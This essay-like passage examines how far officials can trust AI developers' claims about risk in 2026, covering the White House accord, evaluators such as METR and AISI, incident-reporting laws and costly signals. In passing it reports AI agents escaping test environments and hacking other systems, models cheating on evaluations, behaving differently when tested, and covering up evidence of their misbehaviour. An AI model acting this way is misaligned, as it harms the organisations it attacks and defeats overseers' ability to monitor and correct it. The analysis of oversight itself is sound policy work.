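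The White House settled on a voluntary accord, which Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed on 29 September. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) gives its name as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. The companies agreed to adopt internal safety controls, have an independent auditor assess them, and set up a board committee to review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*) and told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

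Five days later Trump created a federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Its job is to keep America ahead in AI and to protect Americans' interests, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The task force adopted its charter in mid-October, Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*.

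### Was distrust the reason?

Olson argues that distrust of AI companies was the critical barrier to quick oversight, but some of the critics he has in mind accepted that the warnings were sincere and objected to who would hold the power. Gavin Baker, a technology investor, said Amodei surely meant what he wrote, though the proposals would help Anthropic's business in the long run. Baker objected because he did not want "a few humans in control of intelligence". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, was also willing to grant that Amodei's concern was genuine, and agreed with him that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but didn't want the industry to regulate itself.

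Trump rejected the warning itself, but the companies' stake may have had little to do with his rejection. He also calls global warming a scam, and that warning comes mainly from scientists with nothing to sell. He might well have dismissed the AI warning even if it had come from a neutral source.

Trump had other reasons to resist a slowdown. He described AI as a race with China with no "second place". Investment in data centres was lifting the economy and the stock market. On the day he signed the accord, he promised never to "stifle the growth" of the technology. Basu writes that Trump had favoured fast AI development from the start.

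US policy was also voluntary before the warnings. A June order let companies give national security agencies early access to their models with the strongest hacking abilities but gave the government no power to block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). If disbelief caused the voluntary approach in September, something else must have caused the same approach in June.

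An official can also believe a warning and still refuse to act. Suppose a slowdown would cost $9 billion and would prevent $10 billion of harm if the danger is real. The slowdown is worthwhile only if the chance of danger is above 90%, so even the manufacturer's warning in the earlier example, which raised the chance to 86%, would not justify it. Someone who thinks that losing to China would be nearly as bad as an AI disaster is in roughly this position. More credible developers would not have changed that person's mind, but a precaution with less of a downside might have.

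The effect of distrust on Congress is harder to judge. RTL Today described Congress as deadlocked on AI, but Senator Rick Scott's complaint that it could not even pass a budget applied to every subject. Distrust may have made agreement on AI harder by giving each side a reason to reject the other's preferred regulator, though Congress has also failed to agree on many other issues where distrust was not the cause.

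Even if distrust was not the main cause of inaction, it could lead officials to ignore true warnings, listen to other interested parties instead, discount scientists who have links to developers, or demand more independent checks.

### Did officials ignore the warnings?

Nobody can yet say whether the September warnings were true, but Amodei's essay contained specific proposals that can be compared with what followed.

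| What Amodei proposed | What had happened by early December |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators with employee-like access to each company, which governments would require | Six companies promised to hire an external auditor by 31 December |
| Shared safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support | The same companies promised minimum internal standards by 31 January, but no limit on their pace |
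| An attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments | The United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents |

Stan (2026) reports the dates in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The accord had set none, and the task force and the companies agreed on them in early December. The pledges remain voluntary.

Officials therefore acted on the least burdensome proposals. Rugaber and colleagues report that companies were already taking some of the accord's steps or had previously promised to. The new commitments did not include slower progress, which Amodei wanted most. Trump said that he had not wanted to do much with China because America was ahead. In November, Amodei (2026) was still proposing principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

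The essay should not be credited with everything in the right-hand column. AI agents had been breaking into real companies' systems all summer, and voters were angry about data centres weeks before the midterm elections. The White House might have arranged something similar without a warning from Amodei.

One of his predictions will be easier to judge in September 2027. If no AI system can hijack large parts of the internet by then, officials will have a reason to give his next forecast less weight. They will need test results to find out, because a capable system might exist without having been used in an attack.

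### Did other interested parties fill the gap?

The president was certainly listening to people with different stakes in AI. On the day of the hoax posts, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was giving a live interview at a technology conference when Trump called him. Huang put him on speakerphone, and Trump told the audience that "the robots will not be taking over". Two weeks later, Huang sat to Trump's right at the White House lunch.

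Nvidia would sell fewer chips if developers trained fewer models. Investors such as Baker and Bill Gurley also have money at stake in how the industry develops. Huang and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, support open-weight models, which other companies can download and adapt. Olson points out that China is unlikely to join a voluntary slowdown, so serious controls might include restrictions on Chinese open models that many American businesses use. Those businesses would have their own reason to oppose the controls.

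An official who discounts Anthropic's warnings because of its interests should discount these parties' reassurances for the same reason. As the arithmetic of discounting showed, reassurance is weak evidence of safety when it comes from a company that alarm would hurt. But not all the chip and software companies played down the danger. On the same Monday, Microsoft published a code of conduct that said AI should not exceed human control.

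The record only partly supports the idea that these parties replaced the developers. Trump already agreed with them, so they had little need to persuade him. The distrusted developers also kept their access. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, sat on Trump's left at the lunch, and Amodei signed the accord after telling reporters that AI had "very real risks". The developers lost the argument about slowing down, but they still helped shape the arrangement that followed.

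A newer group, AI evaluators, may profit from the distrust itself. Some well-connected figures in Washington told Axios they were thinking of founding their own evaluation businesses because nobody could agree on whom to trust. An evaluator that sells safety checks also has a financial stake, because it does better when people are worried.

### Did scientists with links to developers lose credibility?

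The evidence for this effect is stronger. Anthropic suggested METR as an outside evaluator. According to Olson, sceptics replied that METR had so many financial and personal ties to Anthropic that competitors could not accept it. He adds that many safety organisations employ former OpenAI and Anthropic staff, accept free use of those companies' models, or take money from funders who worry about human extinction.

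The Daily Wire went further and called Coxon's resignation an "op". It reported that officers of three campaign groups shared his post within 15 minutes and that all three had links to grants from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. The grants included more than $2.5 million to the AI Futures Project since 2024 and $516,000 to Encode AI in 2025.

The shared funding is a fair reason not to count the three groups as independent witnesses, but it is much weaker evidence of a plot. Groups that campaign for AI regulation would probably share a post like Coxon's at once, whoever funded them. Tallinn may also fund them because he is afraid of AI, and strict rules could reduce the value of his Anthropic shares.

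The article also argued that Coxon was too new and too junior to be worth listening to, and that agreement from his senior colleagues made the theory of regulatory capture more plausible. By that reasoning, no employee could make a warning more credible, because junior employees would be dismissed as uninformed and senior ones as self-interested. The Daily Wire did acknowledge reports that Coxon would lose his unvested Anthropic shares, and it concluded that officials should take the danger seriously whatever the motives behind the warning.

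Officials who discount everyone connected to a developer still have some evidence. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The figure was 10% when the question was about losing control of advanced AI. These are opinions rather than measurements, and some respondents may have worked for AI companies. But the survey predates the planned share listings and Coxon's resignation, so neither can explain the answers.

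This kind of discounting mainly harms technical advice. Few people understand the most advanced models without having worked on them, either for a developer or with its help. If any such tie disqualifies an expert, the government will have few qualified advisers to choose from, just as a strict ban on company ties leaves few qualified vaccine advisers.

### Did demand for independent checks rise?

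Support for independent safety standards was high in the Quinnipiac poll, at 86%, but a single poll can't show that it had risen.

Changes in policy are better evidence. The June order offered government agencies early access to certain models. The September accord added an external auditor, and the December agreement set a date for the companies to hire one. According to ABC News, OpenAI representatives told reporters that the industry needed independent auditors if the government would not regulate. A company has a reason to pay for an outside audit when it knows people doubt what it says.

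Distrust was one possible cause, but a run of break-ins by AI agents would have made outside checks more attractive even if everyone had fully trusted the companies, because an honest company can still miss a fault in its own tests.

It is also unclear how much checking the accord will produce. The companies will hire the auditors, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the result as a continuation of self-regulation. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press he was sceptical of putting so much faith in it. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society said that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies would reduce the danger.

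This effect has the most support of the four. But distrust seems to have created demand for checks faster than it produced checkers all sides would accept.

### Do specific reports fare better?

The government that dismissed public forecasts of disaster acted on a private report. Anthropic and OpenAI told it about weaknesses they had found in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secure. The National Security Agency then asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The New York Times reported the request, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026).

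The government had refused the slowdown that the companies wanted in September. It now wanted one itself, but the companies did not agree to it. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on 5 December, announced no pause. The companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models helping people develop new attacks.

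*Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the visa applications submitted by an Anthropic model spurred the task force's first move, a demand that companies report such incidents. The task force added that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models and fine their providers since August 2026. Some lawyers argue that an exemption for research puts this kind of testing beyond the Commission's reach, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI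 and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

These officials treated the companies as sources worth checking. A cryptographer can test whether a weakness is real, and the State Department can look for 20 visa applications in its own records. Nobody can check in the same way whether AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone. Axios urged readers to take the September warnings seriously but called them vague and "impossible to validate or appraise".

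The cryptography case differed from the September warnings in too many other ways to prove that it turned out differently because the report was specific and private. Codes are the National Security Agency's speciality. Pausing one line of research is a much smaller sacrifice than slowing the whole industry. The findings might also be useful to American intelligence, or to its rivals, so the agency had its own reasons to want control of them. And the public usually hears about private reports only when they have led to action, so the companies may have sent others that officials ignored.

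Specific reports don't always lead to action, either. OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, METR investigated it, and senators of both parties demanded more information. The attack was among the best-documented incidents of the year, but by mid-September it had not brought Congress any closer to agreeing on a law.

Reporting an incident can also be expensive for a company. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a developer with annual turnover of $50 billion admitted that its agents had broken into another company, it could face a fine of up to $1.5 billion. Officials may get few useful reports unless hiding an incident costs more than reporting it.

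## What could make developers' claims about risk credible?

AI developers make three kinds of claims about risk, and outsiders can check some far more easily than others. A capability claim is about what a model can do now, such as break into a company's network, and outsiders can check it by testing the same model. An incident claim is about something that has happened, such as OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face, and an investigator can check it by going through the records. A forecast is about future danger. Nobody can test Evan Hubinger's estimate that AI has a greater than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade, so officials mostly have to judge how credible the forecaster is.

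A remedy that makes one kind of claim more credible may not make another kind any more credible. For example, even the best possible audit of the Hugging Face attack would not establish whether Hubinger is right.

### Testing what a model can do

Governments can now check some capability claims for themselves. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), a report by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes how two OpenAI models attacked a simulated company network. AISI had secured the network more strongly than an earlier one and had not deliberately left a way in. Both models broke in without human help in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never succeeded.

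*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Even with so few runs, its true success rate under these conditions is probably above 78%, because a model with that rate would have only about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row.

OpenAI had rated both models "Critical" for cyber risk, and AISI said its results supported the rating, so officials no longer have to rely on OpenAI's judgment alone.

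The test still doesn't show what a criminal could do with the public versions. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody defended the network during the attacks, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

Confirming that a model can't do something is harder than confirming that it can. AISI has found that AI agents can solve harder tasks when testers give them more computing power, so a model that fails a test with little computing power might pass with more. A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Officials should therefore trust a test that finds a dangerous ability more than one that finds nothing. High scores need checking too, because AISI found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

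AISI has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic under voluntary arrangements, which could tempt it to judge them leniently. There is some evidence that it hasn't. On 28 September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Two months later it published the Zero Energy results, so the criticism doesn't seem to have ended OpenAI's cooperation.

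### How independent are the evaluators?

METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, has closer ties to developers than a government agency does. It has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that these ties disqualify METR, and that an accountant with such ties to a client would have to step aside.

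Gyges also traces METR's funding. METR takes no cash from developers, but they give it free use of their models, which Gyges thinks is worth millions of dollars. METR also received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme funded by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving intended the money for METR from the start, but admits having no proof.

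Rules like METR's are part of the answer. METR refuses donations from employees of frontier developers and promises to disclose any conflict of interest that it can't remove. Its founder, posting online as elizabethbarnes, had earlier written that METR was open to gifts from developers' employees, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR may also depend less on any one donor now that it has raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to its *Updates*.

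Free access is harder to give up, since METR can't test an unreleased model unless the developer provides it. But METR also uses free tokens for its own research and engineering, and it could pay for those.

METR could be biased in different directions. Its staff and many of its donors worry about losing control of AI, which could lead them to overestimate danger, but their ties to developers could also make them reluctant to blame a particular company. Anthropic has much more to fear from a METR report that Anthropic is careless than from one that AI in general is dangerous, because its own executives already say that AI is dangerous. Officials should therefore discount METR most when it says that a company it knows well is handling the risks properly.

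A larger problem is that companies can withdraw from outside assessments. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models and private information about how they used and monitored them. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but it didn't think the agents could have made those deployments very hard to stop.

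The companies had no right to approve the report, but METR let any of them withdraw without the public finding out until they approved the use of their private information. METR also admits that its wish to preserve good relations with the companies influenced its judgment about which redactions to challenge. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that it couldn't firmly defend and that had little bearing on its conclusions.

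All four companies stayed, but readers can't tell whether a fifth joined and then left. In Milgrom's persuasion game, the audience can infer something from a company's silence only if they know the company has information to disclose. METR could remove this doubt by naming the participants before starting work, though some companies might then refuse to take part.

### Evaluators inside the company

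Until recently, evaluators could often test only a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Companies use models internally long before releasing them, and the danger from that use depends partly on how well a company monitors the models. Apollo has a stake in the argument because it hopes to do embedded evaluation itself, but anyone can follow its reasoning without trusting Apollo.

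Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun work with access similar to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's permission. However, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require the team to redact certain sensitive findings. These redactions may remove some of the evidence for the team's conclusions.

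Evaluators can limit this problem by reporting on the redactions. When METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it read the full version and publicly assessed whether Anthropic's redactions were justified. Readers still had to trust METR's assessment, but they no longer had to rely only on Anthropic's word.

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that a bank can't send its supervisor away, while Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. This is Gyges's strongest argument, because it would apply even to an evaluator with no personal or financial ties. Gyges also argues that METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Six people can't watch everything, but auditors in other fields also work from samples, and a company that doesn't know what auditors will look at has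 to be careful everywhere.

Embedded evaluation is expensive. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in it over five years. Accenture also helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so it gains if they think AI is safe. Anthropic's criteria bar evaluators from owning shares in the company they evaluate, but a firm can benefit from the whole industry's growth without owning such shares.

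Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation or what evaluators should be able to see. If developers choose their evaluators, they can replace a critical one with a friendlier one. A government could prevent this by assigning evaluators to companies and collecting the fees itself.

There is already some evidence that outsiders find things companies miss. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. In October METR reported similar results at OpenAI, where a METR employee had worked with someone from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. METR (2026) also expected Anthropic to revise a public risk report as METR's review described. A company that only wanted praise would have had little reason to invite the attacks, though none of this shows that the companies' models became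 safer.

### What the law makes companies report

Outside investigators can examine an incident only if they know it happened, so laws in California, New York and the European Union require developers to report some incidents.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement powers from August 2026 |
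| Deadline for reporting | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Outside audit | Not compulsory | Not compulsory | Not compulsory, but the Commission can evaluate models |
| Whistleblowers | Protects staff who work on severe risks | No protection of its own | EU whistleblower law covers reports of violations |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

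California's law also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. This makes their claims less like cheap talk and more like those in Milgrom's game, in which a company can hide facts but can't misreport them. But the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and a $1 million penalty is only 0.002% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year.

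Large developers in California must publish a safety framework and send the state a summary of each assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They write the framework themselves and can redact their public documents to protect trade secrets or security. New York has a similar law.

Developers also make the first decision about whether an incident is serious enough to report. In California, losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The visa applications that an Anthropic model sent to the State Department probably meet neither test. Anthropic took a week or two to tell the department about them, which would miss New York's 72-hour deadline if the law covered such cases.

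The EU's definition is wider and includes serious harm to property. Developers of the most capable models must test them and manage their risks, but they run those tests themselves. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and restrict a model's sale in the EU. It reportedly plans to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI, which would be an early test of these powers.

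Whistleblowers can reveal incidents that a company decides not to report. California protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the most serious risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. This protection doesn't cover reports to outside evaluators such as METR, although communication with METR was part of the dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers. Adding approved evaluators would close this gap. The law would also need to protect genuine secrets, or companies would have a good reason to tell their safety staff less.

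Investigators also need reliable records. In October, METR warned that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of their misbehaviour and urged companies to protect their monitoring tools as carefully as their security systems. If a model can edit the log of its own actions, even an honest company may give investigators a false account.

Reporting laws have a mixed history. DuPont was legally required to report chemical risks, but it wasn't penalized under that law until 2005, about 24 years after it had recorded birth defects among its workers' babies. Aviation offers a better example. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report safety problems confidentially to NASA, which doesn't regulate them. If they report an unintentional violation within ten days, the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty. The scheme has drawn more than a million reports, though this alone doesn't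 prove it prevented accidents.

A similar arrangement for AI would let developers be honest at less risk to themselves, but companies could abuse it by reporting reckless conduct to escape a fine. Aviation limits such abuse by excluding crimes, accidents and deliberate violations. An AI scheme would need the same exclusions, and someone other than the developer would have to decide when they apply.

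### What a six-week delay reveals

Forecasts of catastrophe are hard to check, so officials may look for sacrifices that suggest the forecaster is sincere. In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to improve its security and the new model's alignment, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. He called the delay very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

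The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5–7% of six weeks. Rivals kept working, and Anthropic's researchers continued to work on smaller projects.

Both figures can be right, because the six weeks are what Anthropic gave up and the two or three days are what everyone else gained. The first figure matters for judging Anthropic's sincerity, but judging whether the delay made the world safer requires the second, because a company could make a real sacrifice that achieves very little.

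The delay counts against one sceptical prediction. Months earlier, after Anthropic had proposed a way to coordinate a slowdown, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* that he thought Amodei wanted to "keep going full speed ahead". Anthropic has now slowed at least one important project. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, drew attention to the delay, and a commenter there added that Anthropic was also moving many researchers from improving models' abilities to working on safety.

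But a costly signal works only if an insincere company would lose too much by copying it. In September Olson reported that Anthropic hoped to sell shares at a valuation of $2 trillion. If looking responsible raised that by 0.1%, the company would be worth $2 billion more. Better security also protects Anthropic's most valuable property from theft. Amodei argues that responsible practices help the company recruit staff and sometimes attract customers. That is good for safety, but it makes the practices weaker evidence of sacrifice.

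Outsiders also need to know that the delay happened. In September 2026, Fortune quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, as wanting "predictable, verifiable pacing" across the industry instead of ad hoc decisions. Evaluators inside Anthropic could confirm that a training run hasn't started, but nothing obliges the company to delay the next one. As Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reported, Anthropic no longer promises to pause if it thinks its models are unsafe.

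Suppose officials think a company is equally likely to be sincere or only pretending to be. If a sincere company would accept such a delay 30% of the time and a pretending one 10% of the time, seeing the company accept it should raise their estimate that it is sincere from 50% to 75%. Even if they were certain of its sincerity, they would still know little about whether its claims were accurate.

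Suppose the company warns of a danger that officials thought 20% likely. A sincere company can be wrong, so it would give this warning 90% of the time if the danger were real and 30% of the time if it weren't. A performer would give it 90% of the time either way. The warning alone would raise the probability of danger to 27%, and the warning and the delay together would raise it to 33%. Complete proof of sincerity would raise it only to 43%.

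The delay doesn't make the reassuring parts of Amodei's essay more credible, including his belief that the right choices can make AI's risks very small. A company's willingness to wait six weeks doesn't show that six weeks is enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts his optimism instead of arguing for it.

### Scoring smaller forecasts

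Officials can learn more about accuracy by asking developers for dated predictions about events that will soon be clear to everyone. For example, a company could state the probability that an AI agent will pass a particular hacking test by June. A standard way to grade such predictions is the Brier score:

score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A company that gives ten events an 80% chance each scores 0.16 if eight of them happen. If only three happen, it scores 0.46, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time.

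This would cost very little. A company could game it by choosing easy questions, so someone else should set them. Researchers later compared Exxon's climate projections with actual warming, which shows that outsiders can grade an industry's forecasts, although the public waited decades for the results.

Officials would have reason to discount a forecaster who kept predicting dangerous abilities that never arrived, and reason to worry if abilities kept arriving earlier than a company predicted. But a good record of forecasting results on hacking tests would not prove that the company was right about extinction, which has no past cases to learn from.

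### Who should run the checks?

The American Petroleum Institute lost credibility partly because it both set safety standards and lobbied, whereas the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations stays out of lobbying. AI developers could follow the nuclear example by funding a joint safety body that has its own staff and takes no position on legislation. The body would need enough money to match the salaries developers pay, and developers would have to share information they would rather keep from rivals.

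Members of an AI industry body could still capture it by controlling its budget, or by insisting on standards that the weakest of them already met. A regulator and an insurer backed the nuclear institute, so its record doesn't show that separation from lobbying would be enough on its own. Without similar pressure, a body for AI could achieve as little as Responsible Care did in its early years.

A levy would make developers pay for research without letting them choose it. A levy of 0.1% of revenue would raise $50 million a year from a company that takes in $50 billion. California tried this with tobacco in 1988, when voters raised the cigarette tax by 25 cents a packet and reserved 5% of the new money for research. The programme has supported independent scientists for decades, but politicians diverted some of the money during the 1990s and campaigners went to court to stop them.

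The same thing could happen to an AI levy, because companies could lobby the people who control the budget even if they couldn't choose the research. Funding alone also wouldn't let researchers study developers' unreleased models, so the levy would need to come with a legal right of access.

Government experts have the best record of making companies' claims credible. The FDA can use evidence from drug companies that the public distrusts because it can reanalyse their trials, and AISI's tests now do something similar for a few AI capabilities. This work requires strong security as well as money for salaries. During one of AISI's cyber tests, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI disclosed this, investigated the causes and strengthened its security, but the incident shows that testing dangerous models can itself be dangerous. Each evaluator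 with access to models also gives thieves another target. Attackers stole a key to public AI models from METR this year, though METR believes they got no sensitive information.

Government testers can be captured too. AISI recruited some of its first leaders from Google DeepMind and has research partnerships with that company and Microsoft. Staff who hope to work for a developer later may not want to offend it. Governments could reduce this risk by requiring waiting periods before staff move between government and developers, but strict rules would make it harder to hire people who understand the models.

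Other checks may also be less independent of one another than they look. AISI helps fund METR, and METR advises the European Commission's AI Office under a paid contract. If all three agreed that a model was safe, officials would need to ask how many had tested it.

Britain and the EU each have part of what a government needs to check developers' claims. Britain's AISI has shown that it can test the most capable models, but it has relied on developers' cooperation to get access to them. The European Commission can demand access by law, but it still pays outsiders for some of the expertise it needs to use that access.
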